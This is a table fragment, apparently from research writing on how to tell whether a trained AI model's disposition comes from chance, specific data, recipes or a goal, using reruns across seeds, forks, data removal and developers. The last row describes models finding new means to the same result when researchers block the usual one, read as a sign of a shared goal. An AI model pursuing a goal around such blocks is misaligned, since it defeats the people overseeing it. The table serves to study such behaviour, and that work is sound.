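| Varies between seeds, but late forks of each run agree | Earlier events in each run settled the outcome | Which events did so, and whether later training could still reverse it |
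| Varies between seeds and between late forks | Chance could still change the outcome late in training | Why training constrains it so weakly; how strong it is in any one finished model |
| Early forks rarely show it, late forks often do | Something in between made it likely in this run | What that was; whether other runs would go the same way |
| Returns across seeds, but disappears when researchers remove certain data and not when they remove unrelated data | The disposition needs that data under this recipe | Whether the same data would produce it elsewhere |
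| Returns across seeds whichever data researchers remove | None of the removed data was necessary on its own | Whether several sources can each produce it; the effect of architecture and reward |
| Returns across seeds, data and recipes from separate developers | The disposition is convergent over a wide range of training | The influence of human text and methods that all the developers use; whether a goal lies behind it |
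| Returns in ordinary tests, but the reruns differ in unfamiliar ones | Training fixed the tested behaviour without fixing how it generalises | Which mechanism each model has, and what it would do in situations nobody has tested |
| Returns in every rerun, and each model finds new means to the same result when researchers block the usual one | The models may share a goal | Whether the goal holds outside the tests; whether a narrower or broader goal fits equally well |
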